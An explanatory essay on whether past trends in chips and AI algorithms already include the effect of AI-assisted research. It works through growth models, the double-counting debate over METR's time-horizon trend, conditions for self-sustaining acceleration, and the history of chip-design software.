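# Do Past Trends in Hardware and Algorithms Already Include the Effect of AI-Assisted Research?

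## What it means for a trend to include a feedback loop

A technology has a research feedback loop when people use it to improve that same technology. Computing has had one for about half a century, since engineers began designing new chips with software that ran on older chips. AI now has one too, because developers use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next AI systems. Over the same decades, computers and later AI systems improved steadily enough that forecasters extrapolate the trends. Extrapolation may be enough if the past trends already include the effect of machines helping with research. But if they include little of it, and machines come to do a growing share of the work, progress will speed up and later milestones will arrive earlier than a straight extrapolation implies.

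Assumptions about AI-assisted research can shift forecasts by years. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than it had before. A significant part of that change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before full automation.

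### The hardware trend, algorithmic progress and effective compute

The hardware trend is the long-run rise in transistors per chip or, more importantly for AI, in computation per dollar. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance, for example through better training methods.

Forecasters often work with a quantity that both curves feed, effective compute:

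effective compute = training computation × efficiency of the algorithms that use it

If a developer trains with four times as much computation and uses algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective compute rises eightfold. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every three to four months.

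Effective compute can rise because chips get cheaper, because companies spend more on chips, or because algorithms improve. The first two raise it only by increasing training computation. AI-assisted research may contribute strongly to one of these three causes and not at all to another.

### Steady, negligible or growing

The claim that past trends "include" AI-assisted research can run together three different views.

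On the steady-loop view, help from machines was a regular part of past progress, and extending the curve extends the help along with it. The amount of help need not have been constant. It could have grown while something else pulled the other way, and there is a candidate: Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviews evidence from computer chips, agriculture, health and elsewhere, and finds considerable agreement that constant research effort does not yield a constant pace of improvement. Better tools may have gone into holding the line. (The equations of growth theory make this balance exact.)

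The negligible-loop view is that machines helped so little that the curve would look the same without them, so any later contribution from AI labour adds to the trend. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* takes this approach. It measures progress in years at recent rates, treats AI-driven software research as an additional acceleration, and gives a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress at those rates will happen in less than one year.

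On the growing-loop view, progress is already speeding up. The main evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speedup.

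A feedback loop can be negligible in 2022 and large in 2026, so the negligible and growing views are compatible if they refer to different years. The steady view is harder to combine with either, because it is true only if AI gave meaningful help to research for most of the period the curve covers.

### The double-counting objection

The main argument for the steady view is an objection raised in a comment thread. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes with 50% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, or grown by a factor of roughly 3.3 each year.

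Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project commented that the trend should be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking perhaps 10% less time than the last. He and his colleague Eli Lifland had done a quick calculation that put AI at the level of human professionals in 2028. Another commenter asked whether the trend line already included AI's help. The commenter argued that engineers had been reporting significant and rising productivity gains from AI assistants for some time, so adding that help to the measured trend was "double-counting". But the commenter allowed that the kink in the chart at the recent Claude models might be the start of the faster curve, in which case new data would soon show it.

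The reply granted that AI assistance had been speeding up progress, but only by single-digit percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero in the data. If the effect kept growing, it could still become large, possibly enough to outweigh a slowdown in compute scaling.

The objector replied that research engineers reported speed-ups of more than 3x, and that an effect that large had to be showing up somewhere. Several people in the thread doubted the figure. A commenter posting as habryka, who programs most days in work that suits AI assistance, reported maybe 1.5x, or 2x in a good week. Someone else pointed out that even a true 3x speed-up in engineering would speed up AI progress much less, because researchers also do other work, experiments have to wait for computation, and about half of the usual pace comes from added computation. One guess was that coding three times as fast might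 make algorithmic progress 30% faster. The objector then agreed that the 3x applied to writing code, and added that the new bottleneck was waiting for experiments to run.

Part of this disagreement arose because participants were discussing two different quantities. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done in a given time. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of progress, and it is usually smaller. Once participants distinguished the two, the remaining disagreement was over whether the research speed-up in early 2025 was a few per cent or a few tens of per cent.

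The objection is right that any help AI gave during the measured years is already in the measured curve and should not be added twice. But the objector also suggested that programmers' productivity had been rising exponentially for about two years and that the curve already took this into account. This argument is weaker, because help that began around 2023 and kept growing would make progress faster at the end of the series than at the beginning, so the curve would bend. The trend would stay straight only if the help was small or if something else slowed down by a matching amount. The METR post noted a possible bend, and fitting the trend to the 2024 and 2025 data alone moved the projected date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier.

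### How much double counting matters

Suppose capability grows 3x a year, and AI assistance already makes progress 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Researchers then make 1.1 years' worth of unassisted progress each year, so the unassisted growth rate is 3^(1/1.1), or about 2.7x a year. If AI later makes progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, capability will grow by the square of the unassisted rate, or about 7.4x a year. A forecaster who overlooked the AI assistance already included in the trend would square 3 instead and predict 9x.

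Suppose the observed growth factor is G a year, and AI speeds up research by a factor of s now and s′ in the future, both measured against no AI. The future growth factor is then G^(s′/s) a year. If G is 3x and the future speed-up is 2x, a present speed-up of 1.5x gives future growth of about 4.3x a year. If the present speed-up is already 2x, the past trend continues unchanged.

This assumes that the speed-up applies to the whole trend. If half of the growth comes from additional computation, as the commenter under the METR post held, and AI does not speed up that half, only the other half grows faster. The last column of the table shows the result for this case.

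| Present speed-up over no AI | Growth per year with no AI, speed-up on whole trend | Growth per year at a 2x speed-up, whole trend | Growth per year at a 2x speed-up, half of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0x | 9.0x | 5.2x |
| 1.1 | 2.7x | 7.4x | 4.7x |
| 1.3 | 2.3x | 5.4x | 4.0x |
| 1.5 | 2.1x | 4.3x | 3.6x |
| 2.0 | 1.7x | 3.0x | 3.0x |

If the reply in the thread was right that the speed-up in early 2025 was under 10%, correcting for double counting lowers the forecast only modestly. If the speed-up was 30%, the correction lowers it a lot. Restricting the speed-up to half of the trend lowers the projected growth in every row but the last, and in the upper rows it has a larger effect than correcting for double counting.

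The formula also needs both speed-ups to have the same baseline, and published figures often use different ones. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. That avoids most of the double counting. METR's comparison period runs to October 2025, when AI was already giving some help. If that help made progress 1.1 times as fast on average over the period, a pace twice as fast as in the period would be 2.2 times the unassisted pace, assuming AI caused the whole difference.

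A small past speed-up is also a poor guide to the next few years if it has been doubling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, model the uplift in coding by assuming that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2x and a doubling of the excess every five months. Those figures imply an uplift of about 1.1x in March 2025, when the comment thread took place, 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June 2027. The research speed-up would be smaller throughout, since these figures are for coding, but they show how someone in 2025 could correctly see almost no effect in the data and still expect the trend to bend sharply soon after.

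If METR is right, the bend came sooner than even these forecasters expected. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Under their most aggressive model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up of that size by then was under 4%.

### Loops with short and long delays

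How soon a feedback loop can show up in a trend depends on how long an improvement takes to lead to better research. Forethought distinguishes three loops by this delay.

In the software loop, AI contributes to algorithmic progress by improving the algorithms, data and training methods used to build the next AI. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, though refining an already trained model can take less time.

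In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the design of chips and of the machines that make them. Manufacturers then have to adopt the new technology in their factories and print a stock of chips, which takes many months. The delay varies considerably because a factory can often start printing a new chip design at once, but a new generation of lithography machines has to be built and installed first. The gains appear in the hardware trend. The same loop existed long before modern AI, with less capable chip-design software running on existing chips and helping engineers design better ones.

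In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, each of which takes years to complete. The factories produce more chips, which increases the computation available for training even if the chips don't improve.

Because of these delays, two years of data could be enough to detect a strong feedback loop in software, but would provide almost no evidence about one in chip production.

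### Four questions for any curve

To decide whether the steady, negligible or growing view fits a particular curve, we need to know whether there was a feedback loop, how strong it was, what other inputs grew at the same time, and whether the curve bent.

A trend includes a feedback loop only if the technology's output reached the people improving that technology during the years the data cover. When an AI system helps biologists, that does not create a feedback loop in AI research.

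*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort yields more capable AI. Any of these steps can be weak, which weakens the whole loop. For example, plentiful AI labour achieves little if every experiment has to wait for chips.

Other inputs can produce a smooth curve without a feedback loop. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) notes that time horizons and training computation both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In its model, spending on computation also drives algorithmic progress, so time horizons grow in proportion to computation. The model assumes there is no runaway software loop, so it isn't evidence against one. But it shows that extrapolation works only if the other inputs keep growing too, a condition that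 proponents of the steady view tend not to state. Under OpenAI's own projection of its computation, the model predicts that AI will reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend implies.

Finding a bend in a trend does not identify its cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four capability measures. Two straight lines described the progress best, one for ordinary models and another two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers had found a new way to train and run models, which can bend a curve whether or not AI did any of the research. The faster pace may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* was written in early 2026, when horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It forecast a return to a slower pace in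 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the gain, made up a sizable share of spending on computation.

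## Growth models in which research tools improve

A research feedback loop can run for decades while the growth rate stays constant. Whether the rate stays constant depends on how strong the loop is and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation for comparing the two.

### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate of technical progress from the research input and the level of technology already reached. Forecasts of AI-assisted research usually build on a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

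g = θ R^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of AI algorithms, and g is its growth rate. R is the research input, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers. The constant θ sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures the returns to extra input. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers would double growth. Economists often set it lower, because researchers in a larger team duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers would raise growth by about half.

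Research productivity, the rate of progress divided by the research input, falls as the technology advances. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.3, a tenfold improvement in the technology halves the growth the same team can produce.

So if β is above zero, a team of constant size makes slower and slower progress, and steady growth needs a growing team. Suppose the number of researchers grows at a rate n. In proportional terms, the extra researchers push the growth rate up by λn a year, while harder ideas pull it down by βg. These balance when

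g = λn / β

Clancy's review supports a positive β for many individual technologies, but the case for the whole economy is less settled. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that entrepreneurs can drop a product that has become hard to improve and start on a newer one with easy gains left, so rising effort per product doesn't prove that ideas in general are getting harder to find. Something similar can happen within one technology. AI developers opened up a new line of improvements when they began to train reasoning models, and a β estimated from older methods may not apply to it.

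### A loop of constant strength

Now let the technology improve the researchers' tools. The research input becomes the number of researchers, N, times a tool multiplier:

R = N × A^γ

The exponent γ is the strength of the loop. When γ is 0, better technology does not make researchers more productive. When γ is 0.25, each doubling of the technology makes them about 19% more productive, and when γ is 1, each doubling makes them twice as productive.

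Putting this into the idea production function gives

g = θ N^λ A^(λγ − β)

Better technology now has two opposite effects. It makes the remaining ideas harder to find, with strength β, and it improves the tools for finding them, with strength λγ. As long as β is larger, growth settles at

g = λn / (β − λγ)

Take λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 and researchers growing at 5% a year. Without a loop, the technology grows at 0.03/0.3, or 10% a year. With γ at 0.25, better tools offset half of the growing difficulty, and the technology grows at 0.03/0.15, or 20% a year. (All these rates compound continuously.)

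Both cases are straight lines on a log plot, even though the loop doubles the growth rate in one of them. A straight trend is therefore poor evidence that machines contributed little to research.

### What happens when the loop gets stronger

Suppose γ rises from 0.25 to 0.5 after years of steady 20% growth, with no immediate jump in the quality of tools. Then λγ equals β, which means better tools exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The denominator in the formula is zero, so no steady growth rate exists.

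The growth rate changes little at first. When the two effects cancel, only the growing number of researchers changes it. Each year it rises by a fraction λn, or 3%, of its current value, which takes it from 20% to about 27% in ten years. The table gives the same calculation for other strengths of the loop.

| γ after the change | Growth rate after 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
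| 0.25 (no change) | 20% | 20% | Stays at 20% |
| 0.40 | 24% | 27% | Levels off at 50% |
| 0.50 | 27% | 36% | Keeps rising by 3% of itself a year |
| 0.60 | 31% | 54% | Becomes infinite after about 42 years |

After ten years, the three stronger loops have produced similar growth rates of 24%, 27% and 31%, although their long-run outcomes are very different. With noisy data, a forecaster would struggle to tell a loop that levels off from one that explodes.

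The curve bends because the loop has become stronger. If the loop's strength had stayed constant and below the threshold, the curve would have stayed straight. Explaining a bend in a real trend this way therefore requires evidence that researchers came to depend more on the technology, relative to its level, than they did before, and not just that they used it.

The curve bends faster when the other inputs grow faster. It bends slowly if the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, but leading AI companies have expanded much faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes both the companies' staff and the chips they use for experiments to be tripling every year. If research input tripled each year and a loop in AI software reached the threshold, the growth rate would double in about a year with the same λ.

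### What a fit to past data recovers

Researchers who estimate β from history usually know how many people worked on a technology, but rarely how much their tools improved. If they use N where the equation should have N × A^γ, the fit recovers β − λγ instead of β. The λγ term is the part of the difficulty that better tools offset.

In the example with γ = 0.25, the true β is 0.3, but the fitted value is 0.15. This error doesn't affect a plain extrapolation, because the fitted value still gives 20% growth.

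The forecast goes wrong if the forecaster notices the loop, which has not changed, and puts γ = 0.25 into the fitted equation. The sum is now 0.15 − 0.15, which is zero, so the model predicts that growth will rise to 27% within ten years, while actual growth stays at 20%. The forecaster has counted the effect of the same tools twice, which is the error that the commenter under METR's time horizon post complained about.

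The same problem affects forecasts of what happens once AI does all of the research. On a steady trend, λ and β are impossible to estimate separately, but their ratio is easier. It equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of the research input:

r = λ / β = growth of technology / growth of research input

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional model, in which better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips once AI does all the research. If twice the algorithmic quality means twice as many researchers, γ is 1, and progress speeds up whenever r is above 1. A forecaster can therefore check whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research input has grown.

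But if the forecaster measures research input by counting people, the result is a ratio r′ that is too high. The correction is

1/r = 1/r′ + γ

where γ is the strength of the loop during the years in the data. Say the measured ratio is 1.2, which implies acceleration. If tools were improving with a strength of 0.25, the true ratio is about 0.92, which implies that progress fizzles out.

The correction is necessary if AI labour replaces the old tools and so ends the old loop, as when an agent writes the code that autocomplete used to help with. If AI researchers instead benefit from better compilers and simulators just as human researchers did, the old loop continues alongside the new one, and the uncorrected ratio is correct. Real research probably mixes these cases, so adding a full loop to a historical fit may double-count by an amount between zero and the full correction.

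For AI software before 2025, the correction is probably small. Suppose algorithms became 100 times as efficient over a period in which AI tools raised researchers' output by 10%. Then γ would be about 0.02, and the correction would lower a measured ratio of 1.2 to 1.17. The correction could be larger for chip design, where the feedback loop is much older.

### Steady growth during a century of automation

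The record for the economy as a whole is much longer. Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. During that time, machines took over much of the work on farms and in factories and offices, and some of the work in laboratories. If automation contributes to growth, why didn't growth speed up?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) starts from an older model by Joseph Zeira in which automation raises economic growth. Income per person in the model grows at g/(1 − α), where α is the automated share of tasks and g is the growth rate of general productivity. Increasing the automated share from one third to one half would raise growth by a third, but US growth has not risen in this way.

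Aghion and colleagues explain this by bottlenecks. Unlike Zeira, they assume that more of one task's output cannot easily make up for less of another's, so total output depends heavily on whichever tasks are scarcest. As machines take over a task, its output becomes cheap and its share of spending falls, while spending shifts towards tasks that are essential and hard to improve. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, known as the cost disease, in 1967.

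Automation adds tasks to the part of the economy that machines improve quickly, but falling prices shrink that part's share of spending. In one simulation where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth settles at a steady rate. The automated share of the economy levels off at about one third, even as machines come to do nearly every task.

The same reasoning works for research. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks. At 2% a year, machines do half of the original tasks after 35 years, and each remaining task gets twice as many people. In the notation used above, with λ at 1, the steady growth rate becomes

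g = (growth from automation + growth in researchers) / β

Automation adds a constant to the growth rate, so the line stays straight. This gives the steady-loop view a proper model. When β is positive, however, a single burst of automation raises the level of technology but leaves long-run growth unchanged, so automation must continue year after year to keep contributing to growth. Extending the line therefore assumes that machines will take over the next tasks at the same proportional rate as the last ones.

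Still, this reconciliation is only a possibility. The simulation with perfectly steady growth assumes that the machines themselves don't improve. When Aghion and colleagues let the machines improve too, growth is generally no longer steady. They get a result closer to US history by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty-year pauses.

### How much of the growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, try to measure the contribution by splitting productivity growth into three parts: machines' improvement at the tasks they do, people's improvement at the tasks they do, and everything else. In US private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. People's improvement and everything else added up to roughly zero.

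They then calculate what would have happened if no further tasks had moved from people to machines after 1950. Machines keep improving in this scenario, but only at the tasks they already did. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 is then at least 87% lower.

The result is consistent with a straight trend that includes a very large contribution from machines. In the computer industry, stopping automation in 1987 removes a smaller share, at least 2.5 of 12.8 percentage points a year. These figures cover all the work of making computers and electronics, not just chip design.

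The large contribution depends on an uncertain measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. By these estimates, machines did about a third of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation actually proceeded at half the estimated pace, machines' minimum lead over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the large contribution no longer follows.

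The result also depends on how easily tasks can replace each other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. A value below 1 means that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and using 0.1 instead lowers the share of growth lost from 87% to 57%.

One of their arguments for a value below 1 is based on spending on computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of private-business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% in 2000 to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of income on it as it got cheaper.

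### Weak links in the forecast

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit total output even when other tasks become far more productive. Software accounts for about 2% of US output. In a simple calculation, infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise output by only 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. Infinite productivity at all cognitive work, taken to be a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth at the lower elasticity.

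These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. For their forecast, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3, and let automation and research speed each other up. Growth then accelerates for at least 50 years, even when they assume that AI only continues the historical pattern. So even the model that provides the most evidence for the steady view does not support extrapolating the past trend unchanged.

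The acceleration is slow, though. Growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be on the old trend. The reason is the same as in the table above. Their measure of overall feedback, Φ, is 0.95 in this version, and growth explodes only if it exceeds 1. With the population growing at 1% a year, growth should eventually reach

Φn / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1% / 0.05 = 19% a year

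but near the threshold it takes more than a century to get close.

Jones and Tonetti run this version under three assumptions about the long run: machines eventually do every task, people always keep 3% of the tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so a forecaster could not use past data to determine which one the economy is on.

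They also ask what would happen if automation everywhere moved as fast as it has in the computer industry. Φ would then be 2.06. Growth would pass 6% a year by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040, and incomes would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed a person.

The figures come from a version marked preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) cites 13% growth by 2040 for the fast scenario but predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. The two disagree mainly about the pace of automation, and past growth can't settle that if AI changes the pace.

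It is also unclear how far economy-wide weak links apply to AI research. An elasticity of 0.3 describes an economy that includes plumbing and nursing, whereas AI research needs ideas, code and experiments. How easily developers can substitute one of these for another, such as more thinking by researchers for a test run, would have to be measured separately. AI could improve quickly at AI research while hospitals and building sites change slowly.

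### Conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training computation, stopped growing. In the notation used here, the condition is λγ > β.

The condition for self-sustaining progress is much stricter than the condition for a trend to bend. In the table, a loop with γ at 0.4 never meets the stricter condition, but growth still rises from 20% to 50% because the number of researchers keeps growing. A trend can therefore have a large upward bend even if AI progress is not yet self-sustaining.

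Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the case in which AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Progress then accelerates if software improves faster than the research effort needed to improve it grows (r > 1). Forethought estimates that efficiency in training and running AI models has doubled about every six months, probably faster than research effort grew, and so expects progress to accelerate in this case.

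The weak point is that Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. This leaves out improvements in tools, which probably matters little for the years in question. It also leaves out experiment compute, the computation researchers use to test ideas, which has grown very quickly. If extra experiments caused part of past software progress, r is lower than it looks, and a fixed stock of chips would hold AI researchers back. Forethought discusses this obstacle and answers that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

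Cunningham and colleagues do not assume full automation. They ask how strong the loop is now, and write the condition as a product of three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is r. The product of the other two is γ, because one describes how better algorithms make AI more capable and the other describes how more capable AI adds to research.

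The return to research is set at 1, on the assumption that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. The estimate of algorithmic progress dates from 2024, before coding agents were common, so AI tools can have contributed little to the progress it measures. This largely avoids the estimation problem.

Capability is measured here with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With that value and a return of 1, the condition holds if each additional point makes research effort at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

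Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was hard to distinguish from zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a productivity uplift of about 4x. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a compounded gain of 9% per point, which is less than 15%.

At 9%, the product of the three quantities is nearly 0.6. If the loop stayed at that strength and the supply of researchers and chips kept growing as before, the steady-growth formula implies that algorithmic progress would eventually run about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think an uplift of 4x is very likely an overestimate. At 2x, the product is a little under 0.3, and progress would eventually run about 1.4 times as fast.

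However, an average over 16 points doesn't show when the uplift occurred. If most of it came with the last few models, the current gain per point is above the average, and Cunningham and colleagues do think it has been increasing. The threshold is also uncertain. They list another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still triple each year, the return to research is then about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per point. The reported uplift would already be enough to reach that threshold.

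### Accelerations that run out

The condition could hold today and fail next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others, which could produce what they call growth spurts. Suppose training has two necessary steps, each taking half of the computation, and AI learns to optimise only one of them. Even if that step comes to need no computation, the total only halves. Progress is fast while that step shrinks, then stalls because the other step still needs as much computation as before.

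Some improvements also have a ceiling. If the low-level code that runs on AI chips already reaches 50% of the speed the hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed. Such gains would make the trend steeper for a while, and a forecaster who extended the steeper trend would overestimate later progress.

Algorithmic progress may also need more computation to be worth anything. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability depends on training computation T and algorithms A like this:

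capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If computation then stops growing, no further algorithmic discovery improves the system. Models that use effective compute as a single quantity can't represent this limit. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which combines AI development with a model of the whole economy, lists this omission among its limitations.

There is some evidence that past algorithms helped mainly at large scale. But developers had good reason to look for such algorithms, because they expected more chips each year. If their number of chips were fixed, they or their AI systems might look for different algorithms.

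### Several loops at once

Several weak feedback loops can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one research sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

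Their formal test uses a matrix that lists how strongly each technology or stock of equipment speeds up the growth of itself and every other one. Growth explodes if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined feedback, is greater than 1. Suppose software and chips are the only two technologies, and a 1% improvement in either one raises its own rate of improvement by 0.7% and the other's by 0.4%, with rates measured in absolute rather than percentage terms. On its own, each would grow by a smaller percentage every year, because 0.7 is less than 1. With both, the eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so growth accelerates.

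This is why an estimate based on software alone can understate the chance of acceleration. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip-technology loop 65% and the chip-production loop 80%, and considers acceleration even more likely with all three together. Trammell and Korinek, in their review of the economics of advanced AI, also emphasize physical production. They find that machines able to build more machines would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, while automated research alone may not.

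In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. With similar equations, Jones and Tonetti find that this takes at least three decades. The results differ largely because the two models automate tasks at different rates. Jones and Tonetti base their rate on history and have machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, or 4% in their fast case. Davidson and colleagues start with the software sector fully automated, and find that bottlenecks in other sectors do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

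## Designing chips with earlier chips

Engineers design new chips with software that runs on existing ones, a practice called electronic design automation. This feedback loop existed for decades before AI could help with AI research, so it is a good candidate for a loop whose effect is already included in a past trend.

### From hand-drawn layouts to design software

In the early 1970s, engineers drew much of a chip's layout by hand, and technicians cut the pattern into plastic film to make the masks used to print the chip. This became impossible as chips grew. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) describes a one-page plot of a piece of a chip measuring a quarter of a millimetre on each side. At the same scale, a whole leading chip of the time would have filled 6,400 pages.

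Software took over chip design work in stages. Simulation lets engineers test a model of a new chip on an existing computer before building the chip. *EDA in IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that IBM first relied on simulation to check the logic of its 3081 mainframe, in the early 1980s. Simulation found 84% of the logic errors before the hardware existed. By 2000, the standard was above 96%.

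With logic synthesis, designers no longer had to choose all the gates, the small circuits that each perform one basic logical operation. Instead, they describe what the circuit should do in each clock cycle, in something like a programming language, and software turns the description into a network of gates. Placement software then positions the gates on the chip, and routing software draws the wires between them. In 2001, Bryant, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Limitations and Challenges of Computer-Aided Design Technology for CMOS VLSI* that the main elements of this process had not changed since the late 1980s. They considered complex chips impossible to build or test without it.

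The software also needs fairly recent computers. Around 2000, one IBM workstation could simulate a processor with a million transistors at 350 clock cycles a second, but an eight-processor system with 128 million transistors at only 10. At that rate, a billion cycles would take more than three years. IBM could simulate a billion cycles in a weekend by spreading the tests over hundreds or thousands of workstations. On an IBM mainframe of the 1980s, simulating one cycle of a multiprocessor system took two seconds.

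Faster computers have not removed the shortage, because the chips being designed have also grown. SemiWiki reported from a 2018 industry panel that designers were using servers with 40 processors and up to a terabyte of memory, and still found them too slow. They had to split chips into blocks of one to three million components and wanted blocks about ten times larger.

### The design productivity gap

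In the 1990s, chip makers worried that designers were falling behind the factories. Spencer and Seitz estimated that chip complexity was growing roughly 60% a year and designers' productivity about 20%. The industry called the difference the design productivity gap.

Later accounts often give the figures as 58% and 21%, but that precision is unwarranted. Foster (2013) reports the same warning, from the chip makers' research consortium SEMATECH, as 40% against 20%. The choice of figures matters a great deal because the growth compounds. The table shows how much more work it would take after ten years to design a chip that uses all the available complexity.

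| Complexity growth per year | Productivity growth per year | Increase in design work per chip over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 18x |
| 58% | 21% | 14x |
| 40% | 20% | 4.7x |

Yet Foster says the industry "never felt the effects". One likely reason is that productivity grew faster than 20%. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated that a designer produced 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001, which is growth of about 33% a year. The firm made the estimate for *Design* (2001), part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), a series of reports in which the industry set out the technology it would need over the next 15 years.

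The estimate attributes the growth to five changes. The last column gives each change's share of the total growth, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up.

| Year | Change | Gates per designer per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Placement and routing done in-house | 5,550 | 10% |
| 1995 | Engineers who cover more stages of the design | 9,090 | 16% |
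| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks of circuitry | 40,000 | 47% |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 11% |
| 2001 | Integrated design software | 91,000 | 16% |

More than half of the growth came from reusing existing circuit designs. The two changes that were mainly software, in 1993 and 2001, accounted for about a quarter. On their own, they would have raised productivity by about 8% a year.

This split probably understates the role of software, since engineers also need it to connect and test reused blocks. The series starts in 1990, when designers were already writing circuits in a hardware description language instead of drawing them, so it leaves out whatever they gained from that switch.

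The productivity figures are rough. A Japanese industry group estimated 360,000 gates of new logic per designer in 1999, more than six times the Gartner/Dataquest figure for that year. Numetrics, a company that sold measurements of design productivity, found little correlation between a chip's transistor count and the effort needed to design it.

Chip makers could also work around the gap by using more memory. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) includes a model in which a team has ten person-years to design a chip. New logic takes the most work, reused logic takes half as much, and memory takes almost none because software generates it. If productivity grows too slowly, the team can fill more of the chip with memory. The number of transistors then keeps rising on schedule, but the chip can do less than it could with more logic.

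### The same chip with and without better tools

The roadmap also contains a model that prices one chip under two assumptions about design methods. Its core is simple:

design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × yearly cost of a designer with tools

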